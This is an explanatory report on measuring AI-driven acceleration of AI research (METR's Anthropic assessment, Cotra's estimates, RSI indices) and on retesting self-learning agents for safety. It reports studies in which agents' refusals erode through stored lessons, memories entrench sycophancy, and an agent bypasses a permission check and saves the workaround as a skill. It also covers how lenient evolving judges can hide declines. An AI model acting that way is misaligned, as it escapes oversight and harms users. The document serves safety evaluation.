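Tests of single agents can't show how strong the whole loop is, so some organisations measure laboratories directly. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Over eleven weeks, METR's team examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

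*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research organisation Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, AECI has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

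The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump followed by the old pace, and that the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more convincing. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Brinsa also mentions that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would make any later speed-up look larger.

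METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this and have to trust METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also had no direct access to the unreleased models. The conclusion is still the best available evidence that AI is speeding up AI development, because people with wide access and no stake in the company reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),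 published the same day, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and writes in a personal capacity. The argument has three steps.

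Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, any acceleration has to come from software. If compute had supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress, software progress would have to run 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

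Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If progress is proportional to the square root of each, and compute stays fixed, labour has to increase 4 to 9 times to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates roughly ten times as much, as if each researcher fit ten working days into every calendar day.

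The answer depends heavily on the second step. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a two- to threefold speed-up would need only 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

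A July note by METR (2026) starts from the amount of code instead. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, their output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$ under the same kind of model. This estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and leaves out any help with other work, so the total increase could be higher, but the estimate doesn't confirm that it is.

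### Research share, research scores and research taste

Anthropic also estimates how much of its research AI carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this, along with the oversight of agents and the use of compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of work. Claude investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's role on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

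By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude rated its own role, so the ratings would be more convincing if people checked a random sample.

Even an accurate share doesn't determine how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, if people spend longer checking its work.

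According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. This ratio measures the effort put into research, not the results, so it would rise even if the extra agent work produced nothing useful.

OpenAI's RSI Index measures a model's ability at work such as fixing research systems, speeding up graphics-processor code, running experiments and helping to improve another model, according to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese introduction to recursive self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. OpenAI has not published the full tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them, so the score is not the share of AI research a model can do, or a measure of how close recursive self-improvement is to complete. The 16-point rise shows that the newer model is better at a set of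 research tasks, but not that its contributions made the model after it better still. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* is a separate benchmark that scores autonomous model research against published, human and frontier-model results.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results, a narrower skill that may matter more for takeoff. On each of eight open-ended problems, the model decides what to try next while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments, so the model's own coding ability doesn't affect the score. The run ends after 40 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor or 120 hours in total. Each model's result is compared with the best attempt by human experts on the same problem. The study recruited 24 experts in all. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the experimental compute gets a multiplier of 2.

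Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. If the result holds in real research, compute for experiments limits software progress less than Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, because choosing better experiments partly substitutes for more compute.

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, while their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both findings can be true because many more experiments late in a run may add only a little to the score, so a slightly better score can correspond to a large saving in compute. That saving is the relevant quantity for forecasting research speed, but the apparent acceleration shows up only in the multiplier and not in the scores.

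TasteVal also gives the model its problem, so it doesn't measure the separate skill of choosing problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 picked the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

### Why a faster laboratory doesn't show that memory is the cause

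METR's assessment is evidence that feedback exists, since AI appears to be increasing the rate at which AI improves. It doesn't establish whether the feedback is strong enough for that rate to keep growing without levelling off. Suppose people contribute one unit of improvement in every cycle, and each unit of improvement produces $g$ more units in the next cycle. With $g = 0.5$, the total per cycle rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88, and levels off at 2. With $g = 1.1$, it rises from 1 to 2.1 and then 3.3, and keeps growing. A laboratory that has just doubled its pace could be near its limit, as in the first case, or at the start of continuing growth, as in the second.

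Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. One doubling can't show whether it does compound. Evaluators would need to measure the pace over several more cycles and estimate how quickly research is getting harder. Burtsev draws the same conclusion from the fuller model. In that model, a loop below the threshold can produce fast progress, and a loop just above it may look ordinary for some time.

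The acceleration also does not show that learning through memory contributed to it. The agents at Anthropic could be speeding up research simply because each new model writes better code, even if it starts every task with no memory of the last. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that writing the code for a single idea used to take up to two days, so some experiments never happened. With AI, the researcher said, the staff now test far more ideas, which is a gain from faster coding. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

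An earlier acceleration in AI shows how hard it is to separate the causes of faster progress. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. But developers had also begun to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer over the same few months, so we can't tell from the timing which of these changes caused the acceleration.

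To measure what memory contributes, a laboratory would have to vary the memory and hold everything else constant. For example, it could let some research teams' agents keep their lessons between projects and erase the lessons of other teams' agents after each project, with the same model and compute budget for both groups. It would then count how many improvements from each group made it into the next model. *Beyond Final Scores* ran a small version of this comparison by erasing AI research agents' findings in the middle of a run, and keeping the findings usually helped. That result supports a benefit within one project, but it doesn't show that memory speeds up a whole laboratory. To test the effect of training on agents' records, the laboratory could train two versions of its next model, one with the records and one without, and compare how well they do research.

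### Improvement by people and AI together

People are still part of the loop in all these laboratories. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for the stronger possibility that AI does most of the work of producing, checking and installing its own improvements, and says that anyone who claims it should specify how much people are involved and where. *RSI Is the New AGI* lists this possibility as the third of Anthropic's scenarios for AI and software development. In the two before it, AI stays below the best human engineers, or engineering keeps accelerating under human control, which Anthropic considered most likely.

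Some researchers think laboratories should aim for that partnership instead of treating it as a temporary stage. In 2025 Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta argued for "co-improvement", in which AI systems get better at doing research with people and the people improve too. They expected this to be safer and quicker to achieve than AI that improves itself. The results on research taste give the idea some support. Models now choose experiments more efficiently than experts on set problems, but they are worse than researchers at judging proposals, so a team of both may do better than either alone.

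Keeping people involved doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. In Burtsev's model, a process that relies heavily on people can still pass on most of the benefit of each improvement, as long as they evaluate and integrate AI's contributions efficiently. A loop that includes both people and AI can therefore be above the threshold too.

It may also be hard to keep people involved as the rest of the work speeds up. Suppose a development cycle takes 100 days, 20 of which go to human decisions and reviews. Removing those 20 days would shorten the cycle by a fifth. If AI does the other 80 days of work in eight, the cycle takes 28 days, and removing the human part would shorten it by more than two-thirds.

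## Retesting safety as the agent learns

Human safety reviews also go out of date when an agent keeps learning after release. Suppose the company that makes the booking assistant tests before release whether the assistant ever pays a deposit without the office manager's approval, and it passes all 300 trials. Six months later the model is the same, but the harness now loads notes that didn't exist during the trials, so those trials didn't test the assistant the office now uses.

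### Refusals that weaken with practice

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent before and after it learned from its own work. The agent practised on ordinary software bugs for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that helped, while its model's weights stayed the same. When the researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, it refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them in its prompt. The share of requests for which it produced a harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

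*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in seven models, using Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, the two methods whose gains mostly disappeared in the Salesforce re-evaluation. The agents practised only on harmless web and household tasks and then received harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of those requests that four of the models carried out before and after learning with Agent Workflow Memory.

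| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, though some of the increases were small. Zhao and colleagues think this happened because lessons from successful tasks describe how to complete a task but not when to stop. They read the cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and most fitted this explanation. In the household tests, however, between 18% and 39% of the cases had a different cause. The first scores had overstated how cautious those agents were, because some harmful plans had failed only through badly formatted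 output. The lessons corrected the format, and the plans then worked.

A longer prompt can also change a model's behaviour, so the researchers replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the BrowserART requests, compared with 51% with ReasoningBank's lessons and 37% before learning. This rules out length as the main cause. But the replacement text didn't appear under the heading that presents lessons as useful experience, so the heading may have caused some of the increase. An earlier study of task scores by some of the same researchers used placebos that avoided this problem.

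Safety can decline early in learning, or suddenly after many rounds of good behaviour. Zhao and colleagues repeated the household safety test every 20 steps with ReasoningBank, and the rate of unsafe behaviour jumped early and then stayed high. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved well until round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Each test had only ten requests, so the timing is approximate, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

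Zhao and colleagues also gave the agents harmful tasks and let them store their refusals in memory. Unsafe behaviour then rose much less, but the agents began to refuse harmless requests and succeeded less often on ordinary tasks. A safety retest therefore has to include ordinary tasks, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

### Flattery that outlasts the conversation

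Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In a chatbot without memory, the damage ends with the conversation, but an agent with memory may save the user's opinion and later treat it as fact. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who insists that throwing things away is never right and recommends a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this to the user's profile. When the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients in a new conversation, the agent tells the clients to catalogue every item they own.

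Mao and colleagues built 1,600 tasks of this kind and ran them with 16 models in two agent programs. Each task consisted of a conversation containing a doubtful claim, then a new conversation with three neutral questions. The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The agents chose what to save, so they may have saved claims they were inclined to believe anyway. That explains only part of the gap, which was still 28.4 percentage points between runs of the same task that did and did not save the claim.

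In 38.8% of runs, the agent's notes presented the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled fact. In 25.0%, the agent left out who had made the claim. Newer models do much better overall. In one of the two programs, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. But even the newest models relied on a claim 40.8% of the time when it had been saved, compared with 16.8% when it had not.

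An agent can't avoid sycophancy by ignoring everything its user has told it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from appropriate uses of memory, and tests whether an agent can tell when a memory should affect its answer. For example, an agent choosing a restaurant should take into account a client's nut allergy, but not a client's belief that nut allergies aren't real.

### Mistaken and planted lessons

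Many bad lessons are true in some situations. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) had an agent write a lesson after each completed task, then measured the effect of adding that lesson to its memory. Many lessons helped with similar tasks but did harm at the edge of where they applied. Narrowing the wording repaired many of them. For example, the booking assistant might write "Deposits don't need approval" after the manager readily approves one for a regular client. It would be safer to write "The manager approved a $40 deposit for this client in May."

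A bad lesson also gains credibility with use. Song and colleagues describe how an agent treats a flawed lesson as a trusted precedent each time it retrieves it. If the agent acts on the lesson and the task succeeds, the success looks like independent support, although it came from the same mistake.

Outsiders can also plant lessons, because an agent that reads web pages, emails or shared documents may save something a stranger wrote and act on it long after the page has gone. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of this problem, including one that links unauthorized actions to false memories of having permission. It also describes how a single shortcut could spread. A coding agent gets around a permission check, receives a high score for finishing the task, and stores the workaround as a skill, which is then used in other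 tasks. A developer later trains a model on the records of those tasks. Deleting the skill after that would not change the trained model.

### When the agent shapes its own standard

Safety scores can also improve because the judge has become more lenient. Developers increasingly let judges change along with the agents they assess. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), for instance, an agent's failures determine how its grading criteria change, and the new criteria guide the next changes to its harness. This keeps the criteria focused on the agent's current weaknesses, but scores from different rounds no longer measure the same thing.

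Gong and colleagues recommend scoring saved versions of the agent with both the old judge and the new one. Let $r(S, J)$ be the rate of unsafe behaviour that judge $J$ finds in agent $S$. Then

$$r(S_1,J_1)-r(S_0,J_0)=\big[r(S_1,J_0)-r(S_0,J_0)\big]+\big[r(S_1,J_1)-r(S_1,J_0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in the agent, and the second is the change in the judge. Suppose the old judge finds unsafe behaviour in 10% of the old agent's trials and 15% of the new agent's, while the new judge finds it in 6% of the new agent's. The agent has become worse by 5 points and the judge more lenient by 9, so comparing the old judge's 10% with the new judge's 6% would wrongly suggest a 4-point improvement.

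Even a fixed, honest judge can miss a decline in an agent's true score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that when a test has a time limit, a series of updates can raise the measured score at every step while the true score falls.

| Version | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved within the limit | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Tasks solved eventually | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Each update makes the program faster on some tasks but leaves it unable to solve others that it used to solve slowly. Tests with a longer time limit would reveal this loss. An evaluator should also run some safety tests for much longer than usual, because an agent may behave well for ten minutes but badly after a day of failed attempts.

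*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge improve, but within limits. The system keeps one judge fixed for a stretch of the search. A challenger can replace that judge only by scoring higher on a fixed set of examples with known correct answers, such as human decisions on papers. The system then discards every score that depended on the old judge. The researchers also found a bias that this check alone would not remove. One evolved reviewer of scientific papers, from a comparison system, accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. When their own system began to reward reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted, it found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates.

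Similar rates aren't necessarily fair, because the AI papers may really have been better or worse. The fixed examples also protect only the abilities they test. If none of them contained invented data, a judge could lose its ability to notice such data while staying accurate on past papers.

### Text memory and weight updates

Storing lessons as text helps with safety because an evaluator can read the booking assistant's notes, compare this month's with last month's, and delete the one about deposits. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* suggests using text for quick, reversible changes and training only well-supported lessons into the weights.

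Reading the notes is a much less reliable safety check than it sounds. A busy agent may have thousands of notes, and the dangerous ones may look like good advice. In Zhao and colleagues' study, each lesson was harmless on its own, but agents became less safe as the harness loaded more of them at once. Shao and colleagues found a similar problem in a system that redesigned its own coding workflow. The system made a seemingly harmless change: it began making three attempts at each program and combining them into one answer. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step favored detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful.

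Nobody can read a weight update in this way. Training spreads a lesson over millions of numbers and may change unrelated behaviour. Shao and colleagues tested two models every ten steps while the models trained on coding problems they had generated themselves. Safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one evolved model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

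A developer who kept the old weights can easily undo an entire weight update, but removing one bad lesson while keeping the good ones is hard. This is easier when lessons are stored as text, but only if the bad lesson hasn't spread. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback has to include summaries and anything else derived from the original memory, and that removing one visible record isn't enough if the memory's influence remains. If the assistant has already turned its note about deposits into a payment script, deleting the note leaves the script unchanged.

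### A procedure for retesting

The evaluator begins by saving a complete copy of the agent at release and at regular points afterwards. Each copy includes the memory, skills, harness, weights and permissions, and the source of each lesson. The best evidence for this step concerns ability rather than safety. In *SEAGym* (2026), an update broke the format of an agent's messages, and the share of current tasks it solved fell to 1 in 20. Saved versions and replays of old tasks helped the researchers find the fault. After the repair, the agent solved 10 in 20 but still failed one old task that it had solved before the update.

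It makes more sense to schedule tests by the number of tasks the agent has learned from than by the calendar, because one office may give its assistant ten tasks a month and another a thousand. Tests should be most frequent at the start, when Zhao and colleagues saw the fastest decline. The booking assistant's maker might test it after 10, 20, 50 and 100 tasks and then after every further 100. A new tool, a new permission or a batch of imported notes should trigger a test at once. Testing only at fixed intervals, however short, might not have caught the refund lesson before the agent used it.

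Each test has to be large enough to mean something. If an agent behaves safely in all of $n$ independent trials, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The exact figure is 26% for ten trials and 1% for 300. The trials also need new wording from time to time, or the agent may learn the test.

The evaluator then repeats the test with the memory removed. If the assistant pays unapproved deposits only when its notes are present, the notes are the likely cause. If it also does so without them, a change to the model or the harness is more likely. This is the best-supported step in the procedure. In 40 cases that Shao and colleagues constructed from misleading past successes, leading models often harmed the user or the business, and none did so without the memory. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also reports that unsafe answers fell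 substantially when the memory was removed. The researchers prepared the memories in both studies, so the results show how much harm a bad memory can cause but not how often agents acquire one.

Limits on what the agent may write can prevent some of the damage. Mao and colleagues gave the model MiniMax-M3 a strong instruction not to save users' claims. In one program, reliance on those claims in later answers fell from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the rate in runs that had saved nothing. The share of runs with a saved claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, but that alone should have lowered reliance by only about two percentage points. The instruction probably also made the model more cautious, and the notes it still wrote were less assertive. The study didn't measure how much useful personal information the instruction kept the model from saving.

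Correcting the agent afterwards worked best when the correction targeted its notes. When the user retracted the claim in conversation, failures on related questions fell from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to edit the note lowered them to 30.3%, and telling it to treat every note as unverified lowered them to 27.8%. A similar instruction raised the share of harmful requests that Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original 99.4%.

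Some systems, such as *GenericAgent* (2026) with its rule of "No Execution, No Memory", keep only lessons that a successful action has confirmed. This would keep out guesses but not the unreasonable refund or the permission workaround, because both succeeded. Gong and colleagues' proposal deals with this better. The agent may suggest new skills, but it can't alter the security tests or widen its own permissions, and something other than the agent decides whether to accept each change.

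Finally, the company should decide before release what will make it restore an earlier version. For the booking assistant, the trigger might be a single unapproved payment, or clearly more failures than the release version had on the same trials. Without such a rule, a company whose assistant has just become much more useful has a strong incentive to explain away a bad result. After restoring an earlier version, the company should monitor the assistant as it starts learning again, because it may learn the same unsafe behavior from the same source.

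There is little evidence for this last step. Gong and colleagues describe how to test recovery but report no experiment of their own. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that even the benchmarks closest to real use reset consent and governance after every task, so they can't show whether a repair lasts. Restoring the software also doesn't recover money already paid out, such as the deposit.

### Developers' thresholds for AI research

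This kind of retest checks for ordinary harm. The leading developers also have rules about a larger danger, that AI will speed up AI development so much that people can't keep it safe. Each developer sets thresholds for stronger precautions, but different developers measure different things.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its threshold on the pace of progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework is still the foundation of its approach. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* separates acceleration from automation.

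| Developer | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
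| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI won't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. This difference matters for self-improvement because a model can speed up research inside a laboratory without being released.

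The definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation. In Anthropic's policy, "compress two years" could mean twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, until version 3.1, which took effect in April, clarified the definition. The two readings differ greatly, since Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes about ten times the research labour. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical level has a similar problem because the framework doesn't define a superhuman research scientist. The essay also objects that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement, which left OpenAI to judge its own model.

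On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration. Acting on a forecast is sensible when the alternative is to wait until the danger is present, but it leaves outsiders little to check. It also meant that Anthropic didn't have to settle whether its existing models had already met the threshold, which METR thought plausible.

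In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that a laboratory with a much stronger new model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait is part of a plan for legislation that includes outside testing and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain.

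Burtsev's model gives a rough estimate of how much the wait could slow the growth of a lead. In the earlier example with a six-month delay, a small lead could double every ten months at best. Adding the whole wait to those six months raises the doubling time to 14 to 15 months. With an original delay of three months, the doubling time rises from five months to between eight and ten. So the wait slows growth proportionally more when the laboratory is moving faster. Because the wait only slows the process, it is useful mainly if people test the model during that time and can still say no at the end.

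### Would these rules notice an agent that improves after release?

The rules focus on models, but a learning agent can improve without a new model. Suppose a laboratory tests a model, finds it below every threshold, and uses it for research. Over the next four months, its agents build up a large collection of notes on how to design and check experiments. They may now be far more useful than the system the laboratory tested, but there has been no training run or launch to prompt another test. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, neither of which reflects what agents have added to their notes.

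Amodei's 90-day wait has the same gap. It would begin when a much stronger model appears, but the agents in this example still use the same model, so their learning would not start it. If a new model arrives and its agents keep learning during the 90 days, the laboratory will also end up using a different system from the one it tested in the first week.

Thresholds based on the pace of progress do better. If accumulated lessons double the speed of a laboratory's research, Anthropic's measure should detect the acceleration, as it would from any other cause, but only after it shows up in results, unless someone forecasts it. OpenAI's framework also covers agents used only inside the company when they substantially advance what AI can do, as well as significant changes in how people use an existing model. A slow build-up of notes could qualify, but someone would have to decide when it became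 significant.

Agents outside the laboratories are even harder to retest, because the maker of a model usually can't see what a customer's agent has stored, and each copy may have learned different things. Most of that learning is irrelevant to AI research, so these thresholds don't need to cover it. Whoever runs the agent is responsible for dealing with ordinary harms, such as weaker refusals.

When a laboratory tests a new model, it could, with little extra effort, load the notes and skills that its agents built up with the old one. The model's behavior in the test would then be closer to its behavior after a few months of use. The laboratory could also limit how much its research agents may learn before it tests them again.

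### Whether to start at all

Better tests may not be enough if nobody knows what to test for. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions for going ahead. Suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the AI wouldn't take over the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. One is a much stronger version of today's AI, which still works mainly through computers. Another is AI that runs factories and robots by itself but reasons in ways that people can follow. In the third, people no longer understand what the AI is doing well enough to give a useful opinion.

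Conitzer considers full automation of alignment research (the work of giving AI the right goals) close to a contradiction in terms, although many researchers hope that AI will do safety research itself. In Conitzer's view, building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work that people did, so they would have no later chance to fix mistakes in it.

Conitzer's argument is strongest against a complete handover. A laboratory could instead use each generation of AI to help check the next, with people able to stop the process at every step. Conitzer does not show that this must fail, but answers that the process may become too fast or too complicated for people to judge.

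Anthropic has done more than any other company to publicise these risks, but in a 2026 essay for the company, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that most of life would continue at its current pace even if recursive improvement succeeded. They reasoned that however intelligent an AI is, learning a drug's effects over decades would still take decades. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy would change suddenly, but it is less reassuring about computer systems, where an AI can act without waiting for anyone.

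Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a capable AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people do, because the successor might not share its goals. It would therefore not improve itself unless it could align the successor. Whether this protects people depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the danger in doing so, and to align the result. Salib thinks the safe orders are much more likely. But an AI that learned to align successors with its own goals could improve itself even if those goals were bad for people. And an agent that adds one note to its memory isn't choosing to build a successor, so it might never have this fear.

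Conitzer also asks why laboratories would go ahead if they believed the risk was too high. Suppose two laboratories each gain 1 from starting the process, and each process does expected damage $r$ to both. If the damage adds up, each laboratory does better by starting whenever $r$ is below 1, whatever the other does. But if both start, each ends up with $1-2r$, which is negative when $r$ is above ½. When $r$ is between ½ and 1, the laboratories therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side's sensible choice leaves both worse off than if neither had started.

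The game changes if two such processes do no more damage than one, for example because they either always end in disaster or never do. With $r$ above 1, neither laboratory would want to start alone. But if one is going to start anyway, the other gains the benefit by joining in and adds no damage. Conitzer compares the laboratories to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, so they should be able to agree not to.

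An agreement is easier in this second game because neither side gains by cheating. But the model assumes that both laboratories estimate the same $r$. A laboratory that estimates it at 0.2 will start whatever the other does, so reassurance about the other's intentions won't change its mind. Conitzer also acknowledges that there is no single moment of starting, so the parties would have to define one. If they defined it as training a new model with AI in charge, a laboratory could keep the agreement and still let its research agents keep improving from their own notes.
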